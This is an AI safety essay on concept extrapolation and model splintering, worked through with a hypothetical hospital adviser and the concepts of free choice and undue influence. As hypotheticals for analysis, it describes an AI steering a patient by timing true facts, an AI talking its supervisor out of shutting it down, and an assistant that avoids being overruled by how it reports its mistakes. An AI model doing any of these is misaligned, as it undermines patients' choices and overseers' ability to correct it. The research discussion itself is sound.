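# Concept extrapolation and model splintering applied to free choice and undue influence

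## What free choice and undue influence mean, and how a new world model can break them

Concept extrapolation is a line of AI safety research on concepts that an AI system learns from ordinary examples and must later apply where those examples give no clear answer. Free choice and undue influence are two such concepts. A developer who builds an AI adviser for hospital patients will want it to inform them without deciding for them. An obvious way to teach it the difference is with contrasting examples, such as a doctor who explains a treatment and a nephew who cuts his aunt off from her friends and then dictates her will.

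Now suppose the adviser improves until it can predict what a patient will choose after each thing it might say to her. Nobody in the original cases could do this. The doctor had a rough idea of how his patient would take the news and left the rest to her. The adviser can't do that in the same way, because when it picks what to say, it also picks her likely decision. It is still instructed to leave her choice free, but what this requires is now unclear, since nobody had to settle the question in the ordinary cases. Perhaps everything it could say now counts as steering, or perhaps nothing does so long as she ends up doing what she wants.

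### How a better model can splinter a concept

A world model is what a system uses to describe and predict the world. It consists of the features the system tracks, the situations the model covers and the probabilities it assigns. The model's ontology is the set of basic kinds of thing in it, such as particles, people or choices. Model refinement means replacing a world model with one that covers everything the old one did and is better by some stated measure, such as accuracy.

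Refining a model usually helps, but it can cause problems for concepts defined in the old model's terms. The new model may allow several reasonable ways to extend such a concept, and they may disagree, which is called model splintering. In the formal version, given in the post *technical model refinement formalism*, splintering depends on whether the concept has a single natural extension to the new model. Each simple extension that agrees with all the original cases is a candidate meaning.

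Franklin, Gorman and colleagues (2023) argue in *Concept Extrapolation* that splintering arises because nearly all human concepts stand for bundles of features that usually occur together. For example, before the twentieth century, a stopped heart could define death because permanent unresponsiveness and a decaying brain reliably came with it. Then surgeons learned to stop a patient's heart and have the patient walking soon afterwards. A police robot using the old definition would arrest transplant surgeons. Doctors now use brain death as the definition, but they would have to revise it again if they learned to rebuild brains.

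In that case the world changed, because surgeons could do something new. The adviser's patient, however, is just like the patients of ten years ago, and only the adviser's model of her has improved. Physics has a closer parallel.

In Newton's mechanics the mass of a body is its resistance to changes in its motion. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Equivalence of Mass and Energy* explains, physicists took it to belong to the body itself, and it could change only if someone removed a part or attached one. The mass of a quantity of gas was the sum of the masses of its molecules, and every observer would get the same figure. Special relativity separates these features. It has a rest mass, which is the figure for a body at rest relative to the observer, and it has a relativistic mass, which grows with the body's speed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy relates them by

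m = m₀ γ(v), where γ(v) = (1 − v²/c²)^(−1/2).

Here m is the relativistic mass, m₀ the rest mass, v the body's speed relative to the observer and c the speed of light. At 60% of the speed of light γ is 1.25, so the relativistic mass is a quarter larger than the rest mass.

Rest mass, like Newton's mass, is the same for all observers, but the rest masses of a system's parts no longer always add up to the rest mass of the whole. The gas in a vessel has a larger rest mass than the sum of its molecules' rest masses, because their energy of motion counts towards the total. Relativistic mass does add up in this case, but it varies with the observer. Suppose an engineer in 1850 is ordered to keep the mass of the gas in a sealed vessel constant. Heating the gas raises its rest mass as a whole but leaves the sum of its molecules' rest masses unchanged. His orders were clear in every case that he or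 his employer had ever met, but they don't determine whether he may heat the gas.

In practice he would never notice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a battery charged with the energy needed to accelerate it to 670 miles an hour, which increases its mass by about one part in a trillion. Physicists today mostly use "mass" to mean rest mass, and anyone who means something else can specify that.

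Philosophers disagree about whether physicists who use the word "mass" today are talking about what Newton was talking about. The historian of science Thomas Kuhn thought they are not, because Newton's mass is conserved while Einstein's converts into energy. Norton (2017), in *Dense and Sparse Meaning Spaces*, replies that it depends on how close together the possible referents are. If coins weigh about 5 grams each and a bag of them weighs 51 grams, the bag holds ten coins, because it can't hold 10.2. When the candidates are this far apart, a word can keep its referent despite a good deal of error in the theory around it, but when they are close together, as mathematical functions are, a slight change of description picks out a different one. Hartry Field took a middle view. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he held that the Newtonians' word referred partially to rest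 mass and partially to relativistic mass, with no fact to settle which.

The same question arises for free choice. If only one thing in the world is close to what people mean by it, an adviser could make some mistakes in learning the idea and still identify the right thing. But a small mistake leads it to the wrong thing when a hundred slightly different ones fit the training cases equally well.

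Newton's mass splintered even though it was a number in an equation. This counts against a claim Franklin and colleagues make in passing, that the only concepts safe from splintering are those with a mathematical formulation. They might answer that the equation is still sound as mathematics, and that only its fit to real bodies failed. But an adviser needs a concept that fits real patients, so this answer gives little reason to hope that a formula for free choice would be immune.

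The candidates can differ much more for moral concepts. Stuart Armstrong, one of Franklin's co-authors, imagines that Homer had programmed an ancient Greek AI to increase people's honour. To people in an honour culture, honour seems to be one definite thing, almost an object, that a man can have or lose. To outsiders, the word covers reputation, personal integrity, chastity, the right to go first and the readiness to take revenge, among much else. Homer's AI might have done tolerably well while these largely went together. When they conflict, it has to choose between an action that improves a man's reputation and one that keeps him honest. Nobody has found a successor to the concept of honour that nearly everyone is content to use, as physicists did for mass with rest mass.

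Concept extrapolation means extending a concept from the situations where a system learned it to situations where its old features no longer go together, while keeping as much of the meaning as possible rather than letting the machine pick at random. The post collection *Concept Extrapolation* gives defining human beings in terms of quantum fields as an extreme case. The step from ordinary advice to accurate prediction of a patient is much smaller, but it may still be large enough to break the concepts of free choice and undue influence.

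### Free choice, undue influence, counsel and manipulation

A free choice is one that counts as the person's own. People agree on many examples of free choices but disagree about what makes them free. Some say the choice must start with the chooser and have no earlier cause, while others say it only has to come from her own reasons in the right way.

Influence on a person's choice is undue when it wrongs her or makes the choice less her own. Undue influence is also a legal doctrine, under which a court can set aside a will or a contract.

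The essay *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, which argues that the everyday idea of free choice is incoherent, uses "counsel" for acceptable ways of changing what a person believes or wants and "manipulation" for unacceptable ones. It also points out that true information often changes what people want, so the difference can't be that counsel changes beliefs and manipulation changes desires. For example, a patient who learns that an operation would keep her in bed for two months may stop wanting it, even though nobody has manipulated her.

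Philosophers have tried other ways of drawing the line. Todd (2013), in *Manipulation*, distinguishes manipulation from both coercion and rational persuasion but does not define it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) starts from typical tactics, such as charming someone into wanting to please, making her feel guilty about her preference, or exaggerating the advantages of one course and playing down those of the other. Noggle (2021), in *Manipulation in Politics*, begins by calling manipulation a means of getting a person to do something she was not at first inclined to do. That also describes a good deal of sound advice, so the definition is incomplete. Noggle's own theory adds more and focuses on what the influencer intends to do to the other person's attitudes. Werner (2024), in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, treats that theory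 as the most significant attempt so far.

These approaches can give different results even in simple cases, such as an adviser that says only true things but chooses them to favour one side. A common shorthand in medical ethics equates manipulation with non-rational persuasion. By that test the adviser may well not be manipulative, since each fact it mentions is a good reason. The list of tactics suggests that it is, because leaving out the drawbacks is a way of playing them down. On an account like Noggle's, the answer depends on what the adviser was trying to do, and it is not obvious that an AI system has the kind of intentions the account requires.

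### Rules that forbid nothing and rules that nothing can satisfy

A developer needs a rule that sorts the adviser's options reasonably well, and she may not need to settle all this to get one. A rule can fail to sort the options at all in two ways. It is vacuous if every action available to the adviser at a given moment, including silence, passes it, and impossible if none does.

A vacuous rule constrains nothing. An impossible rule also fails to guide the adviser, which has to do something, if only by keeping quiet. Because the rule forbids all its options equally, it gives the adviser no reason to prefer the honest ones. Whether a rule is vacuous or impossible depends on the available options as well as the wording. "Do not lie" is vacuous for a machine that can only read out an accurate leaflet, but it starts to constrain the machine once it can compose its own sentences.

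The example and numbers here are invented. A patient has to choose between an operation and a course of tablets. Her adviser is an AI system with four options, and it accurately forecasts the chance that she will pick the operation under each one. It also predicts that the chance would be 60% after long, informed reflection. The last two columns of the table show the results of applying two rules that a developer might well think of.

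| What the adviser does | Chance she picks the operation | "Influence is undue if the adviser foresaw its effect" | "A choice is free if she acts on the wish she then has" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays silent | 30% | Forbidden | Permitted |
| Gives a balanced account | 55% | Forbidden | Permitted |
| States true facts selected to favour the operation | 80% | Forbidden | Permitted |
| Makes a false claim about the tablets | 90% | Forbidden | Permitted |

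The adviser cannot follow the rule about foresight, because it knows the effect of everything it could say. The rule was sensible for people, because someone who foresees another person's decision in detail tends to have a plan to bring it about, and often conceals something as well. The nephew who dictates the will has worked out what his aunt will do if her friends' letters stop arriving, whereas the doctor who explains a treatment usually does not know what the patient will decide. The adviser has detailed foresight but no such plan, and may not care what the person it advises picks.

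Silence can also be influence. The adviser knows that she is at 30% if it says nothing and would be at 55% if it gave her a fair account, so an adviser that wanted her to take the tablets would stay silent. Exempting silence from the rule would make the rule possible to follow, but it would also turn it into a ban on giving advice, and the developer would be left with an adviser that never speaks.

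The rule about acting on one's wish is vacuous. It was also sensible for people, since it separates a patient who walks into the operating theatre from one whose relatives put her there against her will. It didn't need to consider where the wish came from, because ordinary advisers had little control over that, but this adviser has much more. If it lies about the tablets, the patient will very probably come to want the operation and act on that wish without being forced. The lie therefore satisfies the rule, as does everything else.

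Both rules worked reasonably well in the ordinary cases but are unreliable in this one, even though nothing about the patient has changed. Foresight used to go together with scheming, and acting on a wish used to go together with having formed it more or less independently, but neither connection holds under the better model.

It is easy to write a rule that is neither vacuous nor impossible. "Say nothing false" forbids the lie and permits the other three options. But it also lets the adviser move the patient from 30% to 80% by choosing which truths to tell. To prevent that, a developer has to judge the size or direction of the shift, which requires a baseline choice to measure it from. If the baseline is what the patient would choose after silence, the balanced account moves her by 25 points, which counts against the option most people would call good advice. If it is what she would choose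 after long reflection, the balanced account does best, at 5 points below the baseline. But silence is then 30 points below and the lie 30 points above, so a rule based only on distance treats them as equally bad.

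## The case for extending the concepts one change at a time

In response to these failures, Stuart Armstrong would have the developer extend her concept of free choice one change at a time, rather than hold the adviser back until somebody has worked out what free choice means in every possible case. Her concept works well enough under one imperfect model of patients, and her adviser is about to move to a better but still imperfect model. She needs a way to carry the concept from the old model to the new one, and she will have to do the same when the adviser next improves.

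His main reason is that there is no perfect model to aim at. Moral realists hope to discover a complete system of morality and their opponents hope to construct one, but neither side has anything a programmer could implement. Ordinary people manage without such a system by starting with a few rules of thumb and looking for a reasonable way to extend them when they meet a case the rules don't fit.

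Armstrong's *“Generalised” models* gives the example of a Croatian in the 1980s who was a communist and a Yugoslav nationalist. His preferences were strong but underdefined. He could be loyal to all three while Yugoslavia held together, but when it broke up he had to decide which loyalty came first. He probably would not have found the answer by examining his feelings in 1985.

A complete theory would also cover more than the developer needs. A hospital adviser can do its job without knowing what a free choice would be for a creature that edits its own memories. Some hard cases may never need settling, because people can choose not to create them. Armstrong mentions one such case, the morality of dealing with a race engineered to want slavery.

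He also thinks that methods built around an ideal tend to miss the moment when a concept stops working. AIXI, a theoretical agent, assigns a probability to every program that might be producing its observations. If it discovered quantum mechanics, it would shift probability from programs that imitate classical physics to programs that imitate quantum physics. But it shifts probability after every observation, so nothing would mark this shift as the one that calls for re-examining its goal. A hospital adviser could likewise move from guessing to forecasting without ever stopping to reconsider what "undue" means.

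### Moving a score from one model to another

Armstrong writes a model as

M = {F, E, Q}.

F is the set of features, E is the set of situations the model covers, which he calls environments, and Q gives the probabilities. Q(E₁ | E₂) is the probability that a situation is in the group E₁ given that it is in the group E₂.

A simple model of advice might have four features: whether the adviser says anything false, whether he applies pressure, whether he hides his aim, and whether the person later regrets her choice. E contains the cases of the nephew, the doctor and people like them. Suppose, as a simplification, that each case has all four features or none. Under Q, anyone who knows whether one feature is present can then infer the other three.

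Now the adviser moves to a refined model, M∗ = {F∗, E∗, Q∗}, which adds a fifth feature, the accuracy with which the adviser forecasts the patient's response. To compare the two models, Armstrong uses a map q. It takes situations in a part of the new model, E∗₀, and translates each into a situation in the old one, and every old situation has at least one counterpart. Here q can simply drop the fifth feature. Translating the new model's probabilities back gives

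Q∗₀(E₁ | E₂) = Q∗(q⁻¹(E₁) | q⁻¹(E₂)),

where q⁻¹(E₁) is the set of all new situations that translate into E₁. M∗ is a refinement of M if Q∗₀ is at least as good as Q, by some mix of accuracy and simplicity.

The developer also has a reward function R, which gives each old situation a score. Let it be 1 if the influence is undue and 0 if it isn't, with the adviser told to keep the score low. A refactoring of R is a score R∗ for the new model that satisfies

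R∗(e∗) = R(q(e∗))

for every situation e∗ in E∗₀. In other words, wherever a new situation has an old counterpart, it keeps the old score. The equation is silent about new situations that have no counterpart, and these are where refactorings can disagree.

Suppose the patient from the earlier example is choosing between the operation and the tablets. The adviser tells her nothing false and never pressures her, but it can forecast, hour by hour, how she would react to each fact. It waits until Thursday evening to tell her how often the operation succeeds, because a friend who recovered well from surgery has just phoned her. It never tells her why it waited. If she had heard the same fact on Monday, she would have chosen the tablets. She has the operation, recovers, and is grateful.

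| Feature | Nephew who dictates the will | Doctor who explains a treatment | Adviser who times true facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says something false | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Applies pressure | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Hides the aim | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Is followed by regret | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Any weighted sum of the four rows is a refactoring if the weights add up to 1, because it gives the nephew 1 and the doctor 0. The adviser scores 0 and may continue if all the weight is on falsehood, scores 1, the same as the nephew, if it is all on hidden aims, and scores 0.25 if the weights are equal.

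A learned rule could even have a weight with the wrong sign. For example, it might give falsehood a weight of 1, pressure and regret 0.5 each, and hidden aims −1. This rule still scores both human cases correctly, but it gives the adviser −1, which rates its conduct as better than the doctor's. Armstrong points out that such a rule does no damage while the features occur together. A system that could see only the hidden aim would infer the other three and still reach the right total, but the rule can give wrong scores once the features occur separately.

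The same ambiguity can hide a difference between the developer's concept and the one her adviser has learned. She may have falsehood and pressure in mind while the adviser has learned to track hidden aims and regret. The two concepts share no features but give the same answer in every original case, so she would naturally conclude that the adviser had understood her. Armstrong suggests that people in her position record their interpretation of what the system has learned as a set of labelled examples, and keep these out of training. The system can then extend both its own rule and theirs, and report when the two diverge.

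### What makes an extension natural

If every rule that fits the original cases counted as a refactoring, almost any refinement would produce disagreement. For example, "Influence is undue if it involves a falsehood, except for whoever is in bed 12 next Tuesday" also fits them all. Armstrong therefore considers only natural refactorings, which approximately match the old scores on the old cases and are simple to state in terms of the new features. A refinement splinters R unless R has exactly one natural refactoring. R may have none, or it may have several that disagree, as with the adviser who chooses when to mention true facts.

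He admits that "simple" and "approximately" are loose terms, and thinks it would be better to measure degrees of naturalness and of splintering. The looseness matters because simplicity depends on which features the model treats as basic. He notes, for example, that it makes a big difference whether a new feature is temperature or distance from standard temperature. In the adviser's case, the basic feature might be how far her choice is from the one she would have made if the adviser had said nothing, or from the one she would make after long reflection. Each feature makes a different rule simple, so whoever selects the features may settle the dispute over baselines without noticing.

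A commenter on Armstrong's proposal raised a different worry about simplicity, that odd exceptions are sometimes correct. A factory robot sorts two kinds of object, and the manager keeps one of each in a display case for visitors. The robot should leave those two alone, though this is an unnatural extension of its sorting rule. Advice has similar exceptions. A patient may say, "I'll lose my nerve, so keep on at me until I've booked the operation." A rule against pressure should probably make an exception for her. That exception will look arbitrary unless the model records whether she asked for the pressure.

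The map q has a more serious problem. Suppose the adviser becomes open about its aim and says, "I waited until tonight because I expected you to take this better after your friend's call." All four of the original features are then absent. If q drops the fifth feature, it translates this conversation into the doctor's, and the refactoring equation requires a score of 0. All the candidates agree, so nothing splinters and the adviser receives no warning. It is free to steer her towards any choice, as long as it is truthful, gentle and frank and leaves her content.

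To prevent this, the developer has to keep conversations that were accurately forecast out of E∗₀, so that they count as new cases rather than old ones described in more detail. She has a fair reason to do so, since the people who labelled the doctor's conduct acceptable were not considering a doctor who knew what each of his sentences would do. But the equations would work equally well without that reason, because they only describe what follows once she has decided that forecasting might matter.

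### Why each extension should go back to the original cases

Armstrong warns that a chain of natural extensions can end in a concept that is not a natural extension of the original. Suppose the developer's first model records only whether the adviser said anything false. This is good enough for the original cases, where falsehood and pressure always occur together. When she extends this one-feature model to every conversation in the hospital, the only natural extension is that influence is undue if it contains a falsehood. Later she adds pressure as a second feature. Her rule is still defined only by falsehood, so it again has one natural extension. She ends up with a ban on lying that ignores pressure, even though neither step seemed doubtful.

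If she had gone straight from the original cases to the final model, she would have found two candidate concepts, one about falsehood and one about pressure. The two differ on whether a relative who nags truthfully for a week exerts undue influence. This ambiguity was there from the start, but her first model couldn't represent it, so the first extension resolved it by accident.

Armstrong concludes that when a reward comes from training cases, the system should look for splintering by comparing each new model with a model of those cases, not with its own most recent extension. Each improvement in the adviser calls for a new check from that same starting point. The developer therefore needs to be able to redescribe the original cases using features that nobody had thought of when she collected them. She could do this from a recording of the doctor's conversation, but not from a label and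 a ticked box marked "truthful".

Sometimes, though, an intermediate step was a real decision. For example, a hospital board might consider truthful nagging and rule that relatives may do it. If the adviser goes back only to the original cases, it will reopen the question after every upgrade. The obvious remedy is to add the board's ruling to those cases, so the set grows much as a body of precedent does.

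### Keeping the background features the same

The four features in the table varied between the original cases. Other features never varied, so a rule learned from those cases will ignore them. Armstrong gives the example of a system that is trained to tell happy humans from sad ones and ends up replacing humans with humanoid robots. None of the humans in the training data, happy or sad, were robotic, so the data contained nothing to steer the system away from robots.

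His proposal is a feature-preserving reward, which favours situations that resemble the original ones. He scores the resemblance of a situation e as

R_M(e) = log Q(e),

which is close to zero for common situations and very negative for rare ones. He then combines it with the reward learned in training, R_τ. His main version is the product (max R_τ − R_τ) · R_M. He also suggests adding a multiple of this product to R_τ.

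In both versions, the penalty disappears when the training reward reaches its maximum, however strange the situation has become, because the first factor of the product is then zero. Robots that earned the maximum reward for happiness would score as well as happy people. A simple fix is to add the resemblance score directly, which gives R_τ + αR_M, where α sets how much resemblance counts. This keeps the penalty and so tests the idea more fairly.

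To apply it to the adviser, let α be 0.2 and let the training reward be 1 for acceptable influence and 0 for undue influence, the reverse of the earlier score. In nearly all the human examples, the person giving advice could only roughly predict the other person's choice. The frequencies below are invented.

| Kind of conversation | Share of the original cases | Training reward | Reward with the resemblance term |
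|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable, rough prediction | 90% | 1 | 0.98 |
| Undue, rough prediction | 9.99% | 0 | −0.46 |
| Acceptable, accurate prediction | 0.01% | 1 | −0.84 |

An honest adviser who predicts well scores lower than a manipulator who predicts badly. If the original cases contain no accurate prediction, Q is zero and its logarithm is minus infinity, which no benefit to the patient could offset. Armstrong suggests giving the term a minimum value to avoid this.

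The penalty's effect depends on whether the adviser can avoid forecasting. If the adviser can avoid it, it will, and the developer has in effect forbidden accurate prediction. If it can't help knowing what each sentence would do, every option carries the penalty, including silence. Without a floor, every option scores minus infinity and the rule is impossible to satisfy. With a floor, every option loses the same amount, so the ranking doesn't change and the rule is vacuous as far as prediction is concerned. The same formula can therefore fail in either of the ways described earlier, depending on whether it has a floor.

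Armstrong calls his own version almost certainly too restrictive to be useful, and observes that if time is one of the features, it fails as soon as the system has to act after training ends. One of the two repairs he offers is to collect more examples, both good and bad, in which the background feature varies. Some human cases could serve as examples. A wife of forty years may know exactly what her husband will say about a hip operation, and few people would call her influence undue for that reason alone. But she knows how he will respond to only a few familiar subjects, whereas the adviser can compare a thousand sentences it might say next.

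The other repair is to name certain features and allow them to vary freely. A developer might let digestion and brain activity vary independently in a medical system and instruct it to value brain activity. She could also let forecasting accuracy rise while holding truthfulness and the patient's understanding at their usual levels. She would have to choose the list of features carefully. Armstrong describes a taxi-driving system that learns from trips on which every passenger survived and every car was yellow, which gives it no basis for valuing survival above yellow paint. People would readily agree that the color may vary and survival may not, but they would disagree about which features of undue influence may vary, because anyone who thinks accurate foresight is what makes influence wrongful will refuse to let forecasting accuracy vary.

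### Equality, votes for women and the good assistant

Armstrong's evidence that concepts can survive this kind of change comes largely from history. In AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), an interview with host Daniel Filan, he traces a fairly straight line from the American declaration that all men are created equal to votes for women. Legal equality is another of his precedents. People have innate feelings about fairness, but these vary with the situation, and a storyteller can make almost any conduct seem fair by choosing what to emphasise. People turned these feelings into a fairly simple principle that could organise a society. The principle left out a good deal and permits many inequalities, but it stayed reasonably close to the original feelings.

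These precedents support the idea that muddled intuitions can yield a useful concept even if nobody finds a hidden essence underneath. Armstrong argues that if human values had one true form, failing to reach it would be fatal. He thinks they don't, so no theory guarantees either success or failure in extending them.

Armstrong's example of votes for women, however, fits his own formalism poorly. The founders' original cases already included women, and the founders had decided that women should not vote. A refactoring has to preserve the old scores on the old cases, so it would have preserved that decision. The suffragists kept the principle but rejected some of the original examples. Armstrong acknowledges at least a slight contradiction, and perhaps a huge one, between what the founders intended and where the idea ended up. For the adviser, checking back to the original cases therefore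 risks preserving the labellers' mistakes. If the labellers saw nothing wrong with husbands deciding on their wives' operations, a faithful extension will also classify this as acceptable.

The facts also made legal equality easier to extend. Armstrong told AXRP that human rights extend easily because the boundary between humans and everything else is fairly clear, and that they would be harder to define if large numbers of Neanderthals were still alive. The fiercest disputes occur where the boundary is unclear, as with embryos. Accurate prediction has no clear boundary, because accuracy can fall anywhere between a doctor's rough idea of his patient and a complete forecast of her, and developers are filling in that range. Armstrong mentions that edge cases can be treated by drawing the boundary generously or by preventing them from arising. Prevention would mean not building advisers that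 forecast individual patients, which is still possible, whereas it would not have been an option for Neanderthals who were already alive.

He applies the same thinking to corrigibility, the property of allowing people to correct or amend a system. He regards it as the everyday concept of a well-intentioned assistant, extended to machines far more capable than any assistant has been. He distinguishes this from the usual technical approaches, which remove the system's old goal and install a new one. Concept extrapolation should instead look like learning in retrospect, as if the system had been gathering evidence about its goal all along.

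A well-intentioned human assistant tells his employer what she needs to know and does as she decides. An assistant that can forecast her decisions could make sure it was never overruled by choosing how to report its mistakes, while still obeying every order. So a developer must extend the concept of undue influence before extending the concept of a good assistant, or she won't be able to tell whether the assistant is deferring or only appearing to.

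### Objections to the method

Filan's main objection in the AXRP interview concerns features that change all the time. The Bitcoin blockchain, the public record of Bitcoin transactions, is longer today than it has ever been. Each time it grows, a concept could continue as before or reverse. If a person wants her bank balance to be high, she might go on wanting that, or she might want it low as soon as the chain is one block longer. Since the chain keeps growing, every concept seems to be splintering all the time.

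Armstrong accepts this, but replies that only a small share of the possible extensions are useful or acceptable. He gives several reasons for ignoring the strange ones. They are more complicated, and none of a person's other values behaves this way. If asked whether she wanted her values to reverse when the chain grew, she would say no. Strange extensions also tend to cancel out, because for each one that suddenly gives human life no value, another doubles its value, and averaging the two leaves that value unchanged.

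Filan asked why the two should get equal weight, and Armstrong answered that this is exactly like the problem of induction, which asks what justifies expecting the future to resemble the past. The defence is reasonable, since people still forecast the weather without having solved that problem. It works less well for yes-or-no verdicts. A ban on deceiving patients can lapse but can't double in strength, so the strange candidate in which it lapses has no opposite to cancel it.

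Filan also pointed out that a new feature may be as irrelevant as the length of the blockchain or as important as everyone losing consciousness. People can easily tell these apart, and Armstrong relies on that judgement. It is much less helpful when the new feature is the accuracy of an adviser's forecasts. Some people will see this as a technical detail, like the quality of the adviser's spelling, and others as what turns advice into control. Asking them how they want their values to extend may only reveal that they disagree. Elsewhere, Armstrong distinguishes preferences that people have but haven't described in enough detail from preferences that are underdetermined, and says that more feedback resolves only the first kind.

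Another commenter objected that Armstrong treats two different problems as one. Suppose a program trained on pictures of black cats and white dogs learns to sort animals by colour. It fails when shown a white cat because the picture is outside its training distribution, the range of cases it learned from, but its model hasn't changed. The commenter preferred to reserve "splintering" for cases where a learning system adds new features to its own model. Armstrong asked why the distinction was important, given that a remedy for one problem might work for the other. The commenter agreed that the remedies are similar once the trouble has begun, but said that the two are prevented differently, the first by controlling which situations the system meets and the second by changing how it learns.

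Armstrong's definitions cover both, because a model that keeps its features and takes in more situations counts as a refinement. The commenter's distinction still seems useful in the hospital adviser's case. Only the adviser has changed, so screening out unusual patients would not help, but limiting what the adviser learns to forecast might help a lot.

The same commenter noted that most neural networks learn only by changing their numerical parameters, while their formal set of features stays fixed. Such an adviser could become an excellent forecaster without any step that looks like the move from M to M∗, so its developer would have to infer that the step had happened. The commenter suggested defining rewards only by things every later model will retain, such as sensor readings and the commands the system sends. For an adviser, these are the words it receives and sends, with their times.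 A rule written in those terms would still apply after any upgrade, but it could not distinguish an adviser that happened to speak on Thursday evening from one that had calculated the effect of speaking then, if their transcripts were identical.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute made a more basic criticism in 2022. He expects a "sharp left turn", in which a system's abilities carry over to many new domains but its good behaviour does not. He thought some version of concept extrapolation might be a real way to address this if it succeeded far beyond his expectations. But as he understood it, the plan was mostly to have present-day image classifiers ask for labels when the data are ambiguous. He considered that worth doing but shallow, because it helps developers specify a goal for a system they can already direct towards goals, and he believed nobody knew how to direct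 a very capable one. His colleague Rob Bensinger compared making classifiers cautious to building a bridge, and making advanced AI safe to building an elevator.

Armstrong replied that he wanted a system's reward to change along with its world model, so that each gain in capability brings a matching change in its goals. Rebecca Gorman, who works with him, agreed that the advanced problem is more than a larger version of the current one, but said that researchers have to reduce it to something they can study now. Armstrong later told AXRP that the image experiments are a way to develop theory, and that a method's success on images is not a reason to trust a powerful system. Soares was not satisfied, and said he could not yet see what Armstrong's group hoped to build into modern systems or how it would apply to much more capable ones.

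This dispute is partly about different stages of the same job. The refactoring equation assumes that the developer has a score R to extend and that the adviser acts on the resulting score. An adviser could list good candidate meanings for "undue influence" and still say whatever brought in the most operations. Armstrong's method doesn't address that problem, and Soares is right that it would need to. But solving it would not make Armstrong's method unnecessary, since a developer who could direct her adviser perfectly would still have to tell it whether to wait until Thursday.

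Armstrong himself has doubts about the mathematics, which *Generalised models* develops further in category theory, the study of structures through the maps between them. He told AXRP that the result is general enough to describe any change of ontology, so it is easy to construct toy cases in which extrapolation succeeds and others in which it fails. The failures are mostly cases with too many options and too severe a penalty for choosing badly. He did not know whether the formalism was useful except as a tool for thinking, and expected to find out from experiments.

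He also believes that getting the right candidate onto the list is a larger part of the work than selecting among the candidates. He calls asking a human to choose a stopgap for current systems. He hopes that a good world model makes it fairly easy to get the right candidate onto the list, though he calls this a strong belief he has not proved. For example, a system trained on videos of happy people will find that "make such videos" fits its data best, but "make people happy" should rank close behind, well ahead of anything about stock prices or the moons of Jupiter.

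This approach looks less promising for the adviser that times true facts. The candidates in the table all come from features that people already used to recognise undue influence. Many people are troubled that the adviser knew what she would do on Thursday and what she would do on Monday, and chose between the two. No human influencer could do this with any precision, so there was no reason for the original cases to include a feature for it.

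## The case that the concepts do not survive accurate prediction of people

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, doubts that any new feature would help, because he thinks the everyday idea of manipulation rests on a false picture of people. Armstrong assumes that a concept learned from ordinary cases usually has at least one acceptable extension, and that the task is to find it. Byrnes questions this for free choice and related concepts in his 2026 post *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*. If he is right, an adviser that forecasts its patients accurately won't have several good meanings of "undue influence" to choose from, and may have none that still affects its plans.

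### How people picture the self

People often treat their own feelings as properties of whatever caused them, as when someone calls birthdays exciting. Byrnes thinks they do the same with surprise. A person, an animal or a cartoon character whose next move is hard to guess seems unpredictable in itself, not just to an observer who knows too little. When the movements are hard to guess but the result isn't, people say the creature wants that result. For example, someone watching a man drink coffee can't predict each motion of his hand but isn't surprised when the mug reaches his mouth.

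People picture themselves in this way too. Each person feels that something inside them does the wanting, which Byrnes calls the Active Self. In this picture, a free action starts with the Active Self, and nothing earlier causes what it wants. Explaining why it wanted something therefore seems to make the person less free, and the more confident the explanation, the less free the person seems. Someone who knows that an empty stomach releases the hormone ghrelin may feel a little as if ghrelin were controlling him when he starts wanting lunch.

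To decide whether someone was manipulated, people trace the causes of her action back to an Active Self and see whose it is. If Bob lies to a woman about what a button does and she presses it, they trace the press to Bob and regard her as his instrument. They assign blame in the same way, holding a man who brainwashes someone into robbing a bank at least partly responsible for the robbery. An AI that talks its supervisor out of shutting it down has undermined her will.

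This fits the original cases well. The aunt's will traces back to her nephew, and the doctor's patient made her own decision, because nobody tries to trace it further back than her.

### Why accurate prediction loosens the distinction

The adviser traces the causes of her choice further back. On Thursday evening she wants the operation because her friend has just phoned, and the call moved her because she once watched her father spend a year in bed. Her reaction also depends on earlier facts about her upbringing and her body. The chain never reaches an uncaused desire. If her choice is free only when it begins with her, then it isn't free whether the adviser lies, gives a balanced account or keeps quiet, and a rule that protects free choice is impossible to satisfy.

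Byrnes compares this with writing the code for a computer interface or balancing a pile of rocks. Nobody doing either has any notion of letting the interface or the pile realise itself. A programmer who declines to think about what her code will do isn't thereby respecting its choices. He expects increasingly capable systems to see people in much the same way.

The developer might hope that her adviser will keep the false picture, as people do. Byrnes takes this hope seriously because false pictures are often harmless. The moon seems to follow a person walking at night because intuitive vision places it at the wrong distance from the Earth. Someone could plan routes to the moon at NASA and still see it this way. An early AI system might likewise keep thinking of people as free, and do a great deal of useful work before the error caused any trouble.

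But the illusion is harmless at NASA because the engineer relies on physics, diagrams and earlier trajectories instead of her visual impression of the moon. If the adviser works the same way, it will plan with its forecasting model, and the idea of manipulation will exist only in an intuitive model that its plans never use. Byrnes concludes that "do not manipulate her" will constrain the adviser less as its forecasts improve.

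The comparison isn't quite fair to the developer, since NASA has no reason to design spacecraft around the illusion. She could require the adviser to check each plan against the older idea of manipulation before acting on it. She would then have to specify how to translate a forecast into the terms of that idea, much as Armstrong's map q translates new situations into old ones. If the older idea requires an uncaused self, no forecast will translate into a free choice, so the check would reject every plan.

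Byrnes limits his claims to what he calls brain-like AGI, a hypothetical machine that learns and forms desires roughly as a human brain does. He declines to comment on large language models, which learn much of their vocabulary for influence from human writing. He is pessimistic partly because he only knows how to give a brain-like system fairly simple and concrete goals. The worry that the ordinary idea is incoherent doesn't depend on this engineering problem, and would apply to any adviser that took the idea literally.

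### "Counsel" as a word of approval

Byrnes also argues that people tend to call an influence counsel if they like it and manipulation if they don't, just as a man may call himself firm and his brother stubborn. He thinks this fits the picture of the Active Self, because people treat motives they welcome as their own and unwelcome ones as urges that get in their way.

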